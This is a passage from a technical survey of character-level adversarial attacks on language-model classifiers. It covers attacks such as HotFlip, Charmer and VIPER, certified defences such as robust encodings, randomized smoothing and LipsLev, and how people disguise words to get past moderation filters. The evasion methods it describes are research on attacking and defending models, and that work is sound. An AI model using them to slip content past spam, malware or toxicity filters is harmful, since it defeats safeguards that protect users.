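| BERT, further trained on successful attacks | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| BERT behind an ordinary spell checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| BERT behind the best word-recognition defence | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

One chosen edit was enough to make BERT less accurate than guessing, which would get about half of the reviews right. People could still tell the sentiment in 48 of 50 attacked reviews, compared with 49 of 50 untouched ones.

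Adding letters did the most harm and swapping them did the least. BERT splits an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces, and almost every new misspelling of "beautiful" gives different pieces, so an attacker can try many different inputs and keep whichever works best. An older kind of model that looks up whole words treats nearly all those misspellings as the same unknown word. Its accuracy was lower than BERT's on clean reviews (79.2%) but higher after one edit (58.6%).

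The defence is a separate program that processes the text before BERT does. It predicts each intended word from its first letter, its last letter, the unordered set of letters between them, and the surrounding words. Because the program ignores the order of the inner letters, swapping them has no effect, and BERT's accuracy stays at 88.3% even after two swaps. When the program does not recognise a word, it can leave the word unchanged, pass it to a second program with a larger vocabulary, or replace it with a neutral word such as "a".

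The second program gave the most accurate corrections, with 6.9% of words wrong compared with 10.6% for the neutral word, yet the neutral word protected BERT slightly better. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by sensitivity, the number of different outputs an attacker can produce divided by the number of misspellings tried. Sensitivity was 11.3% with the neutral word, 14.7% with the second program and 30.3% when unknown words passed through unchanged. A correction that is wrong in a predictable way gives the attacker fewer outputs to choose from than one that is usually right but varies.

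### Giving many misspellings one code

Jones and colleagues took this idea much further. Their robust encodings leave the attacker so few distinct inputs that a computer can check them all.

One defense sorts the 100,000 most frequent English words into groups and gives each group one code. A misspelling gets the code of the most frequent word it could have come from. BERT then learns its task from the codes and never receives the original spelling.

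The difficulty is deciding which words should share a code. The string "aut" could be a misspelling of "at" or of "aunt". If the two words have different codes, the attacker can use "aut" to make one look like the other. If they share a code, this attack fails, but BERT can no longer distinguish "at" from "aunt" even in a correctly spelled sentence.

Jones and colleagues tried two ways of grouping words. The simple one links every pair of words that share a misspelling and puts everything connected by a chain of links into one group. This can put "at" and "about" together even though they have no misspelling in common. The more selective one starts with each word in its own group and keeps merging groups as long as this improves the score

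γ × Fid + (1 − γ) × Stab

Stab is higher when each word's misspellings map to fewer codes, and Fid is higher when frequent words keep their own codes. Jones and colleagues set the weight γ, which balances the two, to 0.3.

To find the worst case for a sentence, a program lists the codes that each word and its misspellings can produce, then runs BERT on every combination. If "miserable" can produce two codes and the other three words one each, two runs of BERT cover all 431,842,320 variants. In practice, the selective grouping left only one possible coded version for 66% of film reviews, and for 25% of texts in the least favourable of the six datasets. The researchers counted the 0.009% of test texts with more than 10,000 coded versions as successes for the attacker.

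If BERT gives the right answer for every coded version of a text, it is certified to withstand any allowed misspelling of that text, regardless of how many queries or how much computation the attacker has. The table gives average accuracy over six language tasks when the attacker may misspell every word.

| System | No attack | Beam search | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | too many texts to check |
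| BERT behind the word-recognition defence | 78.2% | 35.3% | too many texts to check |
| Robust encodings, simple grouping | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Robust encodings, selective grouping | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The protection lowers accuracy on clean text by about ten points. In *FiRo*, Nguyen and Chen (2023) show how the encodings can alter a correctly spelled sentence about a television host recovering from a minor heart attack in Los Angeles. "Host" becomes "heart", "minor" becomes "mother", and "Los" becomes "less". BERT can partly adapt to such substitutions because it learns from encoded text, but some of the information is lost.

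### How much the beam search missed

The beam search in the table works through a sentence one word at a time and keeps the five most promising versions at each step. To save time, it tries only four random misspellings for a short word and only deletions for a longer one. For "miserable", it tries seven of the 389 available misspellings.

With the selective grouping, accuracy was 76.1% without an attack, 73.4% under this search, and 71.3% in the exact worst case. The search lowered accuracy by 2.7 points, when a drop of 4.8 was possible under the same rules. It missed more than two fifths of the texts that an attacker could have made the model misclassify.

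Extra effort could also gain the attacker at most 2.1 points. A wider beam or a faster computer might find some of the missed texts, but no attack that keeps to the rules can push accuracy below 71.3%. The other systems in the table have no guaranteed minimum. Against plain BERT, an attacker has little left to gain, because a search that takes little compute has already reduced accuracy to 6.6%. Against the word-recognition defence, accuracy is still 35.3%, and Jones and colleagues think the true worst-case accuracy is far lower. So search effort may matter most against a system like this one, which stops a crude attack part of the time but has no guarantee.

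The encodings also make it possible to compute exact accuracy against an attacker who may misspell only b words. Average accuracy falls as b rises from zero to four and then levels off. On each of the six datasets, four well-chosen misspellings do as much damage against this defence as one in every word, even though the larger budget allows vastly more texts.

### Which letters the attacker may touch

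These results depend heavily on rules unrelated to the number of edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues' Charmer attack broke robust encodings once it could use characters other than lowercase English letters. The researchers also relaxed the other rules one at a time, and the table shows how often the attack then succeeded.

| Rule removed | Word-recognition defence | Robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
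| None | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| Leave words under four characters alone | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| Do not edit the same word twice | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| Keep the last character | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| Keep the first character | 98.58% | 88.93% |

Letting the attacker edit a word more than once barely helped, but letting it edit the first letter defeated robust encodings on most texts. With all the rules removed, Charmer succeeded on every text against both defences, and against word recognition it needed only 1.28 edits on average. Jones and colleagues' guarantee covers only attacks that follow their rules, so a claim such as "robust to one typo per word" is incomplete without a list of the permitted typos.

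The rules protect the meaning of each word, but someone evading a filter only needs readers to understand the whole message, so a changed first letter or an extra space may well be acceptable. In *MockingBERT*, Jezabek and Singh (2022) tested the effect of spaces by attacking film reviews protected by robust encodings, with up to ten misspelled words in each. Accuracy was 72.6% when the attacker could change only letters and 33.8% when it could also add or remove spaces, which was worse than BERT with no defence (38.8%). The encodings treat each word separately, so "defini tely" is encoded as two unfamiliar words.

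The size of the budget can also determine which defence works better. Nguyen and Chen let the attacker alter between zero and seven words. Their defence, FiRo, uses the neighbouring words to replace each word with a known word at most one edit away. When the attacker could query the complete system freely, FiRo beat robust encodings up to three altered words, or up to five if BERT had not been retrained to suit the defence. Beyond that, robust encodings did better.

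Nguyen and Chen also warn that results at high budgets may be misleading because the edits can change the correct answer. In one of their examples, "Tom testified against John" contradicts "Tom refused to turn on his friend". Changing "Tom" to "Tim" in the second sentence removes the contradiction, so a model that changes its answer may be right. The reader test by Pruthi's group covered texts with only a letter or two out of place, so it is weak evidence about sentences with a mistake in every word.

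### Replacing edits with access and queries

HotFlip, the white-box attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues, ranks letter changes with the gradient, which measures how the model's error J would respond to a small change in each part of the input. To estimate the effect of replacing letter a with letter c at some position, it calculates

∂J/∂x(c) − ∂J/∂x(a)

where x(a) and x(c) are the inputs that stand for the two letters at that position. An insertion or deletion counts as a series of replacements, because all the later letters in the word move along by one place.

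To make several edits, HotFlip runs a beam search on these estimates. With a beam of width w and r edits, it needs roughly w × r forward passes through the model and as many backward passes. A search that has to query every option needs about w × r × n × 26 queries for a text of n characters and a 26-letter alphabet. For the 98-character story about Soweto, with nine edits and a beam of ten, HotFlip needs about 90 forward and 90 backward passes, compared with some 229,000 queries for the other search.

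The beam search fooled the news classifier on more than 90% of stories, even when success required the model to be at least 90% confident in the wrong label. A greedy version did less well, especially at high confidence. Both did far better than an attacker with no access to the model's internals, but that attacker tried random changes, so part of the gap came from its poor search method. Charmer needs only the model's scores, and on film reviews it fooled BERT every time with an average of 1.47 edits. An attacker without access to the model's internals can still keep the number of edits low by making more queries.

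Jezabek and Singh measured this trade-off on longer film reviews. They compared the exhaustive search for one edit with their own method, which first scores each word as a naive Bayes spam filter would, but with positive and negative reviews in place of spam and legitimate mail. Calculating the scores requires labelled reviews but no queries. The method then misspells the highest-scoring words in turn, with up to four attempts at each.

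| Search | Words changed | Average queries | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 1 | 1,574 | 89.6%, 66.8% |
| Word scores | 1 | 133 | 88%, 72.6% |
| Word scores | up to 40 | 83 | 88%, 26.6% |

The attacker who could misspell 40 words did far more damage than the exhaustive attacker, with about a nineteenth of the queries. When limited to 20 words and one attempt at each, the same attacker still lowered accuracy to about 60% with at most 20 queries. The exhaustive attacker makes the fewest edits in the table but uses the most queries. A cap of one edit would therefore keep it in the test and exclude the attacker that does most of the damage with far fewer queries.

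A similar difference in effort may explain why training on attacks sometimes works. It hardly helped BERT in experiments by Pruthi's group, where the model did not cope with attacks on new words. When Ebrahimi and colleagues trained on random replacements, the attacker's success rate fell only from 98.16% to 95.63%. Training on replacements chosen with the gradient lowered it to 69.32%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on single edits found by Charmer, and the success rate of one-edit attacks fell from 64.02% to 20.34%, though accuracy on clean text also fell by about five points. Training seems to work better when the simulated attacker has searched for damaging edits, so the defender needs the resources for that search too.

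### The same level, different numbers of edits

Some tests set an attack level instead of counting edits. Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, built attacks based on how people distort words in practice, such as leaving out vowels or putting symbols between letters. They ran each attack at levels of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The level is the share of words to attack. For some attacks it is also the chance of changing each letter in a chosen word, so the number of edits grows with the square of the level.

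The next table shows this calculation for an invented text of 20 six-letter words, each with two vowels, assuming that every attack reaches its full share of words. The last column gives the accuracy that Eger and Benz measured on real sentence pairs for RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT. The model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It scored 90.4% without an attack, and guessing gives about 33%.

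| Attack | Edits at levels 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 | Accuracy at the same levels |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off the last letter | 4, 10, 16 | 79.8%, 72.9%, 72.0% |
| Remove the vowels | 8, 20, 32 | 72.2%, 51.6%, 41.0% |
| Insert symbols between letters | 4, 25, 64 | 76.0%, 52.3%, 34.7% |
| Replace letters with lookalikes | 5, 30, 77 | 53.1%, 35.3%, 34.4% |

At level 0.8, one attack makes 16 edits and another about 77, so a ranking of attacks at that level partly reflects how much each one changes the text. Eger and Benz acknowledge that their levels are not comparable across attacks. They found that RoBERTa's loss of performance increased roughly linearly with edit distance, and concluded that a successful attacker needs above all to change many characters.

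That conclusion fits their attacks, which pick words and letters at random. It does not fit an attacker who searches for damaging edits, since a single chosen letter edit lowered BERT's accuracy by 44.5 points in the tests by Pruthi's group. Even among random attacks, the type of edit matters. At level 0.2, cutting off last letters and inserting lookalike characters take about the same number of edits, but the lookalikes leave accuracy 27 points lower. Eger and Benz attribute this partly to characters that RoBERTa does not recognise, which also break the text into more pieces.

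### Typos in recent language models

Chatbots and similar models seem to cope better than BERT with accidental typos, as one might expect, since the enormous amounts of text they learn from include typing mistakes. Results for edits chosen by an attacker are less encouraging. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues used Llama 2, a chat model from 2023, to classify film reviews, the faster version of Charmer fooled it on 95.47% of them with an average of 2.55 edits.

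Most later tests leave out the search for the worst edit. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) used a method that falls between accidental typos and a deliberate attack. They gave models a definition such as "a young swan" and asked for the word, here "cygnet". They used a gradient calculation to find the most important words or word pieces in the definition, then inserted a random letter or digit into one to 16 of them. With two typos, the definition might read "a youneg s5wan".

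The test used only definitions that each model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. After one typo, it was 86% for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, 93% for the 9-billion version and 95% for the 27-billion version. With more typos, the larger models also lost accuracy but stayed ahead of the smaller ones. The Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models showed the same pattern. All of these models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

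Tsuji and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model that repair typos. They switched off the 0.5% of internal units that responded most specifically to misspelled words. In the largest Gemma model, accuracy with one typo fell from 95% to 91%, and accuracy on clean text also fell by four points. The model apparently handles typos partly with units that it also uses for clean text.

Larger models are not always more robust to typos. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested 18 open models in several languages, using simulated typos based on each language's keyboard layout. Small and large models both lost noticeable accuracy, and adding more worked examples to the prompt did not make them more robust. In both studies, size did not remove the problem, but the results differ on how much it helps, perhaps because recalling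 a word from its definition depends directly on vocabulary, which larger models have more of.

Tests of this kind often set a rate of typos rather than a maximum. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) describes a procedure that draws the number of typos at random for each prompt, then doubles letters or replaces them with neighbouring keys. At a rate of 5%, a prompt with 100 word pieces that could receive a typo gets five typos on average, but some copies get two and others eight. This is a sensible model of careless typing, but an attacker with a budget of five would choose the five typos that did the most damage, or fewer if fewer were enough.

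Realistic slips also differ between writing systems. People usually type Japanese through an input method, software that converts the sounds they type into characters. Choosing the wrong conversion can replace a whole word. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) therefore tests such errors alongside ordinary typos. One slip may count as several edits, so a character budget that suits English may be too small for Japanese.

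High accuracy on heavily damaged text is not always a good sign. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six leading models programming tasks with altered instructions and ran the resulting code on the original tests. Even after the researchers removed 90% of the instructions, the code passed in 85% of cases. The models could not have read most of what the task required, so they were probably reusing solutions they already knew. They also often ignored small edits that changed what the task asked for. A model's accuracy can therefore stay flat as typos increase simply because the model has recognised a familiar problem. Ismailov and Asanova recommend testing whether a model changes its answer when an edit changes the meaning.

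## Proofs that hold up to a stated number of edits

Jones and colleagues computed an exact worst case for robust encodings, but nobody can do this for most classifiers. Researchers instead attack the classifier and count the texts it still gets right, and that count depends on how long they let the attack run. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) attacked several classifiers with Clare, a program that inserts words as well as replacing them. They stopped any attack still running after ten minutes and recorded it as a failure. On long satirical news articles, every attack against their own defence ran out of time, so its measured robust accuracy of 93.2% was just its ordinary accuracy.

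On shorter news stories, the Clare attack averaged 4,253 queries per text against a rival defence, RanMASK, and 8,891 against CERT-ED, because RanMASK took longer to answer. RanMASK kept 77.3% of its answers correct and CERT-ED 67.9%. Huang and colleagues attribute this difference to the extra queries against CERT-ED. If they are right, RanMASK looked more robust partly because it was slow, and an attacker willing to wait could make more queries.

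Defences that survive their designers' attacks often fail later. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) report in *RS-Del* that researchers broke six of nine defences accepted at a leading 2018 conference before it took place, and thirteen more defences soon afterwards. A certificate avoids this because it also covers changes that no known attack would find. The RS-Del proof limits only the number of edits the attacker can make, and allows unlimited computation and full knowledge of the classifier, the defence and its source of randomness.

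A text's certified radius is the largest number of edits that its certificate covers. Certified accuracy at r edits is the share of texts that a model classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least r.

### Voting on copies with words removed

RS-Del and CERT-ED both use randomized smoothing, which replaces a classifier's single answer with a vote. The defender makes many copies of the incoming text, deletes each word from each copy with a fixed probability, runs the classifier on what is left, and takes the most common label. In CERT-ED, an edit is one inserted, deleted or replaced word. The method also works on characters or, as in the original RS-Del experiments, on the bytes of a computer program.

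Suppose an attacker replaces r words, and the defender deletes each word with probability p. If the same positions are deleted from the original and altered texts, the two copies are identical whenever all r replaced words are deleted, and the classifier must give them the same label. This happens with probability p^r, so the attacker can influence at most a share 1 − p^r of the votes.

Let μ₁ be the winning label's share of the votes on the original text and μ₂ the runner-up's. In the worst case, every vote the attacker can influence moves from the winner to the runner-up. The winner still wins if

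μ₁ − (1 − p^r) > μ₂ + (1 − p^r)

Solving for r and rounding down gives the certified radius in CERT-ED:

r = ⌊log_p((2 + μ₂ − μ₁)/2)⌋

Insertions and deletions change the text's length, so the full proof compares the original and edited texts through their longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order. The proof shows that replacements do the most damage, so the formula also covers any mixture of insertions, deletions and replacements. The defender only needs to delete words, even though the attacker may insert and replace them.

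In a hypothetical example, 90% of the words are deleted from each copy of a spam email, and the classifier labels at least 95% of the copies "spam" and at most 5% "legitimate". The formula gives log₀.₉(0.55) = 5.67, so the certified radius is five words.

| Words changed | Chance that a copy loses all of them | Lowest possible vote for "spam" | Highest possible vote for "legitimate" |
|---|---|---|---|
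| 1 | 90.0% | 85.0% | 15.0% |
| 2 | 81.0% | 76.0% | 24.0% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 67.9% | 32.1% |
| 4 | 65.6% | 60.6% | 39.4% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| 6 | 53.1% | 48.1% | 51.9% |

With six changes, the proof no longer rules out a flipped label, but the label might still hold, because the last row assumes the worst about every vote the attacker can affect.

No computer can check every possible set of deletions, so the defender estimates the vote from a sample. CERT-ED uses 1,000 copies to choose the label and another 4,000 to find a cautious lower limit for μ₁ and upper limit for μ₂, with 95% confidence, so the certificate could occasionally be wrong. The certificate also applies to the exact vote rather than the sampled one. If an attacker found the five most damaging changes in the example, "spam" would still have 54% of the exact vote, but a fresh sample of 1,000 copies would give the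 wrong majority about once in 200 attempts. An attacker who can resubmit the same text many times could exploit this, so the number of queries still matters.

### How much text the defender deletes

The attacker's words must disappear from most copies, so a large radius needs a high deletion rate. If all the copies agree, the largest possible radius is three words at a deletion rate of 80%, six at 90%, 13 at 95% and 68 at 99%. High deletion rates leave the classifier very little to read, and at 99% an average email of 228 words shrinks to about two.

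Huang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on texts with words missing and tested CERT-ED on five datasets. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then the median certified radius in words.

| Dataset (average words) | No defence | 80% deleted | 90% deleted | 95% deleted | 99% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (38) | 94.8% | 93.3%, 2 | 91.7%, 3 | 87.8%, 3 | 25.1%, 0 |
| Film reviews (231) | 93.5% | 89.6%, 1 | 88.3%, 2 | 85.6%, 3 | 68.0%, 6 |
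| Spam (228) | 98.0% | 97.8%, 3 | 97.8%, 6 | 97.8%, 10 | 84.2%, 25 |
| Unreliable news (270) | 99.2% | 98.9%, 3 | 98.3%, 6 | 96.1%, 10 | 86.9%, 19 |
| Satirical news (385) | 94.2% | 95.6%, 2 | 93.2%, 5 | 92.1%, 8 | 85.8%, 16 |

A median radius of six means that at least half of the texts have a certificate for six words or more. For spam and unreliable news at a 90% deletion rate, six is the most the formula allows, so raising the median would require deleting more words, even with a better classifier. For film reviews, the classifier limits the median because its votes are too divided.

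Certification takes between 2.4 and 5.8 seconds per text on one high-end graphics processor, because the classifier must run 5,000 times. That may be acceptable for a suspicious email, but certifying every message on a large service could take too much computation, especially with a bigger model.

On Windows programs, RS-Del lowered a malware detector's accuracy from 98.9% to 96.5% at a deletion rate of 99.5%. Its certified accuracy was 91% at 128 bytes. Checking every variant within 128 edits would take more than 10^308 runs of the detector, while RS-Del needs a few thousand.

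A fixed deletion rate suits some text lengths better than others. Deleting 99% of the words leaves almost nothing of the texts in the news-topic data, while a long article can lose most of its words and still be recognisable. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore raises the rate with length. For a text of n words, it deletes a share 1 − k/n, subject to a minimum rate, so that long texts keep about k words on average. If k is 23, a text of 230 words loses 90% and one of 460 words loses 95%. This makes the proof harder, because an attacker who adds words also changes the deletion rate. Compared with the fixed-rate methods, *AdaptDel* increased the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average across four datasets, while ordinary accuracy fell by at most two points.

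*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) certifies decisions on inputs that combine text with another part, against an attacker with a budget of d for the text and ε for the other part. For common ways of randomising text, the worst case depends only on d and not on which words the attacker adds, so the defender need not search through possible additions.

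### Limiting how fast the scores can change

LipsLev, the method in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, comes from the group behind the Charmer attack. It needs no random copies, so its certificate has no sampling error. It uses a classifier whose scores can change only by a limited amount with each character edit. If one edit can lower the correct label's lead by at most 1, and the lead is 2.7, then two edits leave it at 0.7 or more.

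A limit of this kind is called a Lipschitz constant. Let g(S) be the lead of the predicted label over another label on text S, and G the Lipschitz constant of that lead. For any other text S′,

|g(S) − g(S′)| ≤ G × dist(S, S′)

so the label keeps its lead over that rival for at least

⌊g(S)/G⌋

edits. The certified radius is the smallest such number over all the rival labels. Most work on Lipschitz constants measures distance between lists of numbers and does not apply directly to text. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), an overview of the subject, notes that Levenshtein distance meets the mathematical requirements for a distance, which lets the idea carry over.

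The classifier is a small convolutional network, which slides a window of five or ten characters along the text, computes numbers at each position and adds them up. To find G, the researchers calculate how much one edit can change the numbers that represent the characters and how much each later layer can magnify that change, then multiply the results. Only the input consists of characters, and later layers work on sequences of number lists, so the researchers measure changes with an extension of Levenshtein distance that takes into account how far each list moves.

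This calculation gives no useful guarantee for an ordinary network. One such network was 86.1% accurate on sentences from film reviews, but its G was about 450, and the researchers could not certify any text for even one edit. They therefore divided each layer's output by its own constant during training, which keeps G at or below 1. Accuracy on the same data fell to 65.6%, and certified accuracy at one edit rose from zero to 10.7%.

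The main experiments used three variants of the method. For each dataset, the table gives the variant with the highest certified accuracy at one edit. Where two figures appear, the first is for one edit and the second is for two.

| Dataset | No attack | Accuracy under Charmer | Exact worst case, one edit | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 74.8% | 62.2%, 46.5% | 62.1% | 38.8%, 13.9% |
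| Film-review sentences | 69.7% | 45.3%, 26.1% | 45.2% | 18.7%, 1.8% |
| Whole film reviews | 74.6% | 67.4%, 59.8% | 67.4% | 31.4%, 5.9% |
| Fake news (50 texts) | 98.0% | 92.0%, 79.3% | 92.0% | 91.3%, 75.3% |

At one edit, Charmer finds almost every text that an attacker could flip. The gap on news topics between 62.1% accuracy under attack and 38.8% certified accuracy therefore arises because the proof is conservative. About two thirds of the texts that the classifier gets right but the proof cannot certify are safe at one edit, so low certified accuracy alone does not show that a classifier is weak. At two edits, the exact check took too long to run, so the true worst-case accuracy on news topics could be anywhere from 13.9% to 46.5%. An attacker with more resources might push accuracy far below 46.5% or not lower it at all.

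LipsLev is fast because it needs only one run of the classifier. It took about 0.01 seconds per news story, while checking every one-edit variant took 29 seconds. For the much longer fake-news articles, the times were 0.014 seconds and 16 minutes. This speed made it practical to test up to ten edits on 1,000 of those articles. Ordinary accuracy was 95.9%, and certified accuracy was 88.9% at one edit, 76.0% at two, 38.5% at four, 15.8% at six and 4.3% at ten.

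### Which method gives the stronger guarantee?

LipsLev's designers tested RS-Del on characters, deleting 90% of them. On news topics, RS-Del certified 4.6% of texts at one edit, against 38.8% for LipsLev, and lowered ordinary accuracy from 74.8% to 48.2%. On film-review sentences, it certified more than LipsLev did (22.4% against LipsLev's 14.6% on the same model). But they applied RS-Del to networks trained for LipsLev, apparently without retraining them on texts with missing characters. RS-Del's designers recommend this retraining because smoothing usually works poorly without it, so the test probably understates RS-Del's performance.

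In the AdaptDel paper, Huang and colleagues object that LipsLev works only for convolutional networks and has much lower accuracy and much smaller guarantees than smoothing. The accuracy gap is clear, since CERT-ED classified 91.7% of news stories correctly with 90% of the words removed, 17 points more than LipsLev with the full text. The radii are harder to compare because CERT-ED counts words and LipsLev counts characters. A single character edit can affect at most two words, for example by adding a space in the middle of one. A radius of six words therefore covers any three character edits, and also any amount of respelling confined to six words. By that conversion, CERT-ED offers a stronger guarantee on long texts.

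Extending LipsLev to the transformer networks behind BERT and modern chatbots would be difficult. Their Lipschitz constant is unbounded unless they are redesigned, and they take word pieces as input, so a single edit can change how the text is split. Smoothing avoids both problems because it uses only the classifier's outputs.

### Edits that change the right answer

Neither kind of proof accounts for meaning. Huang and colleagues give the example of "He likes cat", which is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". If the task is to tell whether the man likes cats, a classifier with a mathematically correct certificate of radius one for the first sentence must get the third one wrong.

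One response is to allow only synonyms, as some earlier certificates do, but CERT-ED points out that the guarantee then doesn't cover an attacker who inserts a single word. Huang and colleagues prefer to distinguish between tasks, because the sentiment of a review can depend on one adjective, while signs of fake news are usually spread through the whole article. Their results fit this. At a 90% deletion rate, the median radius is two words for film reviews and six for unreliable news articles, although the texts have similar lengths. The smaller radius for reviews may be partly correct behaviour, because changing two or three words can turn praise into criticism. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues concede that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that keep the meaning.

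### Attackers beyond the radius

A certificate for six words gives no guarantee against an attacker who can change seven. The spammers in Lowd and Meek's experiments added between nine and 149 words to get half of the blocked spam through, and Biggio and colleagues' filters let everything through by the time 50 words had been changed. Those filters were older, but the results suggest how many words a spammer might be willing to add or change. CERT-ED's median radius for spam is ten words at a deletion rate of 95%, and only 25 at 99%, where accuracy drops by about 14 points.

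Huang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may make many edits. They respond that smoothing also helps outside the certified range, although they can only measure its effect there, not prove it. They tested CERT-ED at a 90% deletion rate against TextFooler, which swaps words for near-synonyms. Robust accuracy on spam rose from 36.2% without the defence to 95.5% with it, and on film reviews from 8% to 54%. Attacks on film reviews took 173 seconds on average, up from 12. The ten-minute limit applied here too, so a longer or stronger search might succeed more often.

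For malware, Huang and colleagues argue that the number of edits tracks the attacker's effort. Many attacks on malware detectors make one small change after another while keeping the program working, so the edit distance grows roughly with the number of steps, and an attacker has reason to keep it low. This is a better case for an edit budget than most text studies offer, but it assumes that the attack works this way. A smarter search could still succeed in fewer steps, as the slower version of Charmer did on news stories.

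The median malware radius of 137 bytes is also tiny compared with the files, typically about 0.06% of a program. Huang and colleagues reply that small edits matter in practice. They ran a commercial set of rules for recognising known malware and found that in 83% of matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule. An attacker could therefore evade most of those rules with changes small enough for a 137-byte certificate to cover.

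The RS-Del paper also tested six published attacks with no cap on edits, four of which went well beyond the certified distance. RS-Del had the lowest attack success rate for four of the six, and it cut the success rate of one attack with no previously known defence by 20 percentage points.

A defender can also give stronger guarantees to the inputs that attackers are most likely to alter. Malware authors want a malicious file to pass as harmless and seldom gain from the reverse. Huang and colleagues adjusted the share of votes needed for each label, which raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without losing accuracy but weakened the guarantees for harmless files.

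## Disguised words: what readers can decipher and what evaders write

How far an attacker will go beyond a certified radius depends partly on who has to read the result. A spammer may lose a sale with each word altered. Someone posting insults on a social network can alter more words without losing money, but has to stop before the insult becomes undecipherable, because then it has no effect.

### Replacing letters at a rising rate

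Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, built a program called VIPER that replaces characters with similar-looking ones, such as an "e" with an accented "e". It goes through a text one character at a time and replaces each with probability p, whatever it did to the others. Like a typo rate, this replacement probability sets the average amount of change, not a maximum. In a text of n characters, the average number of replacements is

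n × p

At p = 0.1, VIPER would replace about ten of the Soweto story's 98 characters on average. It uses no queries to the target model and no knowledge of it, so an attacker needs almost no resources to run it.

The mildest version of VIPER gives each letter one fixed accent. A harsher version replaces a letter with any character whose official description names the same letter. The harshest chooses replacements by comparing pictures of characters, so it can also turn an "h" into a "b" or alter a number.

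Six people with native or near-native English tried to type out the original sentences. They got 75% of the accented sentences exactly right, compared with 72.5% of the untouched ones, so the accents hardly affected their accuracy. With the harsher versions, they made more errors as p rose. The table compares their result with those of several programs attacked with the description-based version. The second column follows from the definition of p.

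| p | Chance that a six-letter word changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | A program that works out pronunciation loses 40% of its performance |
| 0.4 | 95% | Programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on fall below 60% of their normal score |
| 0.8 | over 99.9% | People still recover at least 93% of characters |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | A detector of toxic comments loses 30% of its score |

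The toxic-comment detector did better relative to the other programs than the last row suggests. However, its scoring makes the loss more serious than it looks. Guessing earns 0.5 out of 1, so a 30% loss takes the detector more than halfway to the score it would get by guessing.

The programs did about equally badly on the mild accents and the description-based replacements, although people found the accents much easier. A budget stated as a value of p is therefore a poor guide to how hard a text is to read.

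VIPER also wastes most of its changes. At p = 0.1, it lowered the toxicity score of 24.1% of toxic comments, and in 55% of those cases it had happened to alter one of 20 offensive words on the researchers' list. Someone who disguised only the offensive words would presumably succeed more often with fewer edits.

A defender can easily undo predictable replacements. When Eger and colleagues converted each unusual character to the ordinary one it most resembled, the programs regained almost all the performance they had lost to accents. The more varied replacements were harder to undo. Even after the researchers trained a program on altered text and gave it information about the shapes of letters, its score for finding phrases in sentences was below 60% of normal at p = 0.9.

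### When a word stops being readable

A reader who recovers 93% of characters still makes about four errors in a 60-character sentence. The six volunteers were also trying to decipher each sentence, which someone scrolling through a social network may not bother to do.

Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, asked paid workers directly about legibility. The workers saw two altered versions of a word, without the original, and chose the more legible one or said that both or neither were legible. Their dataset, LEGIT, has about 30,000 judgements. The altered versions differed in the share of letters replaced and in how closely each replacement resembled the original letter.

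A limit on changed letters is a good substitute for asking readers only if those two quantities predict the workers' answers. A simple statistical model that used only those quantities was right about whether a word was legible 68% of the time, compared with 51% for always giving the same answer and 87% for a model that used pictures of the words. The simple model did much worse on words with more than 40% of their letters replaced, which is probably where a tester most needs to know whether a budget is still realistic.

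Seth and colleagues conclude that the usual limits are too cautious, because the one or two edits that Pruthi's group allows cover only a small part of what people can read. They also found that VIPER's description-based replacements become very hard to read at high rates, which seems to conflict with the 93% figure. Both results can be right, since a reader who has the whole sentence and takes some time can decipher a word that looks illegible at a glance.

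The LEGIT judgements concern single words without a surrounding sentence, so they probably understate what people can read in practice. They could also overstate it, because a worker could call a word legible and still misread it. For example, "ban" looks legible to someone who doesn't know that the original word was "man", so Seth and colleagues left out three-letter words.

### Evading the filter without losing the audience

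People often call language altered to get past automatic moderation "algospeak". *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) describes a trade-off in which each change makes a message harder to detect but also harder to understand. It defines a threshold, the Majority Understandable Modulation point, beyond which most of the audience no longer understands the message. A perturbation budget above that point is unrealistic for an attacker who wants a wide audience.

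To look for such thresholds, the researchers disguised roughly one to five of the most telling words in each of 20 false statements about COVID-19, using seven kinds of disguise. They asked language models whether each statement was misinformation and, separately, what the disguised words had been. The table gives their estimates for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

| Disguise | Changed words at which it misses half the statements | Changed words at which it fails to recover half the meanings |
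|---|---|---|
| Code words | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Paraphrases | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Abbreviations | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Respelling as another known word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Spelling by sound | 5.2 | more than 5 |
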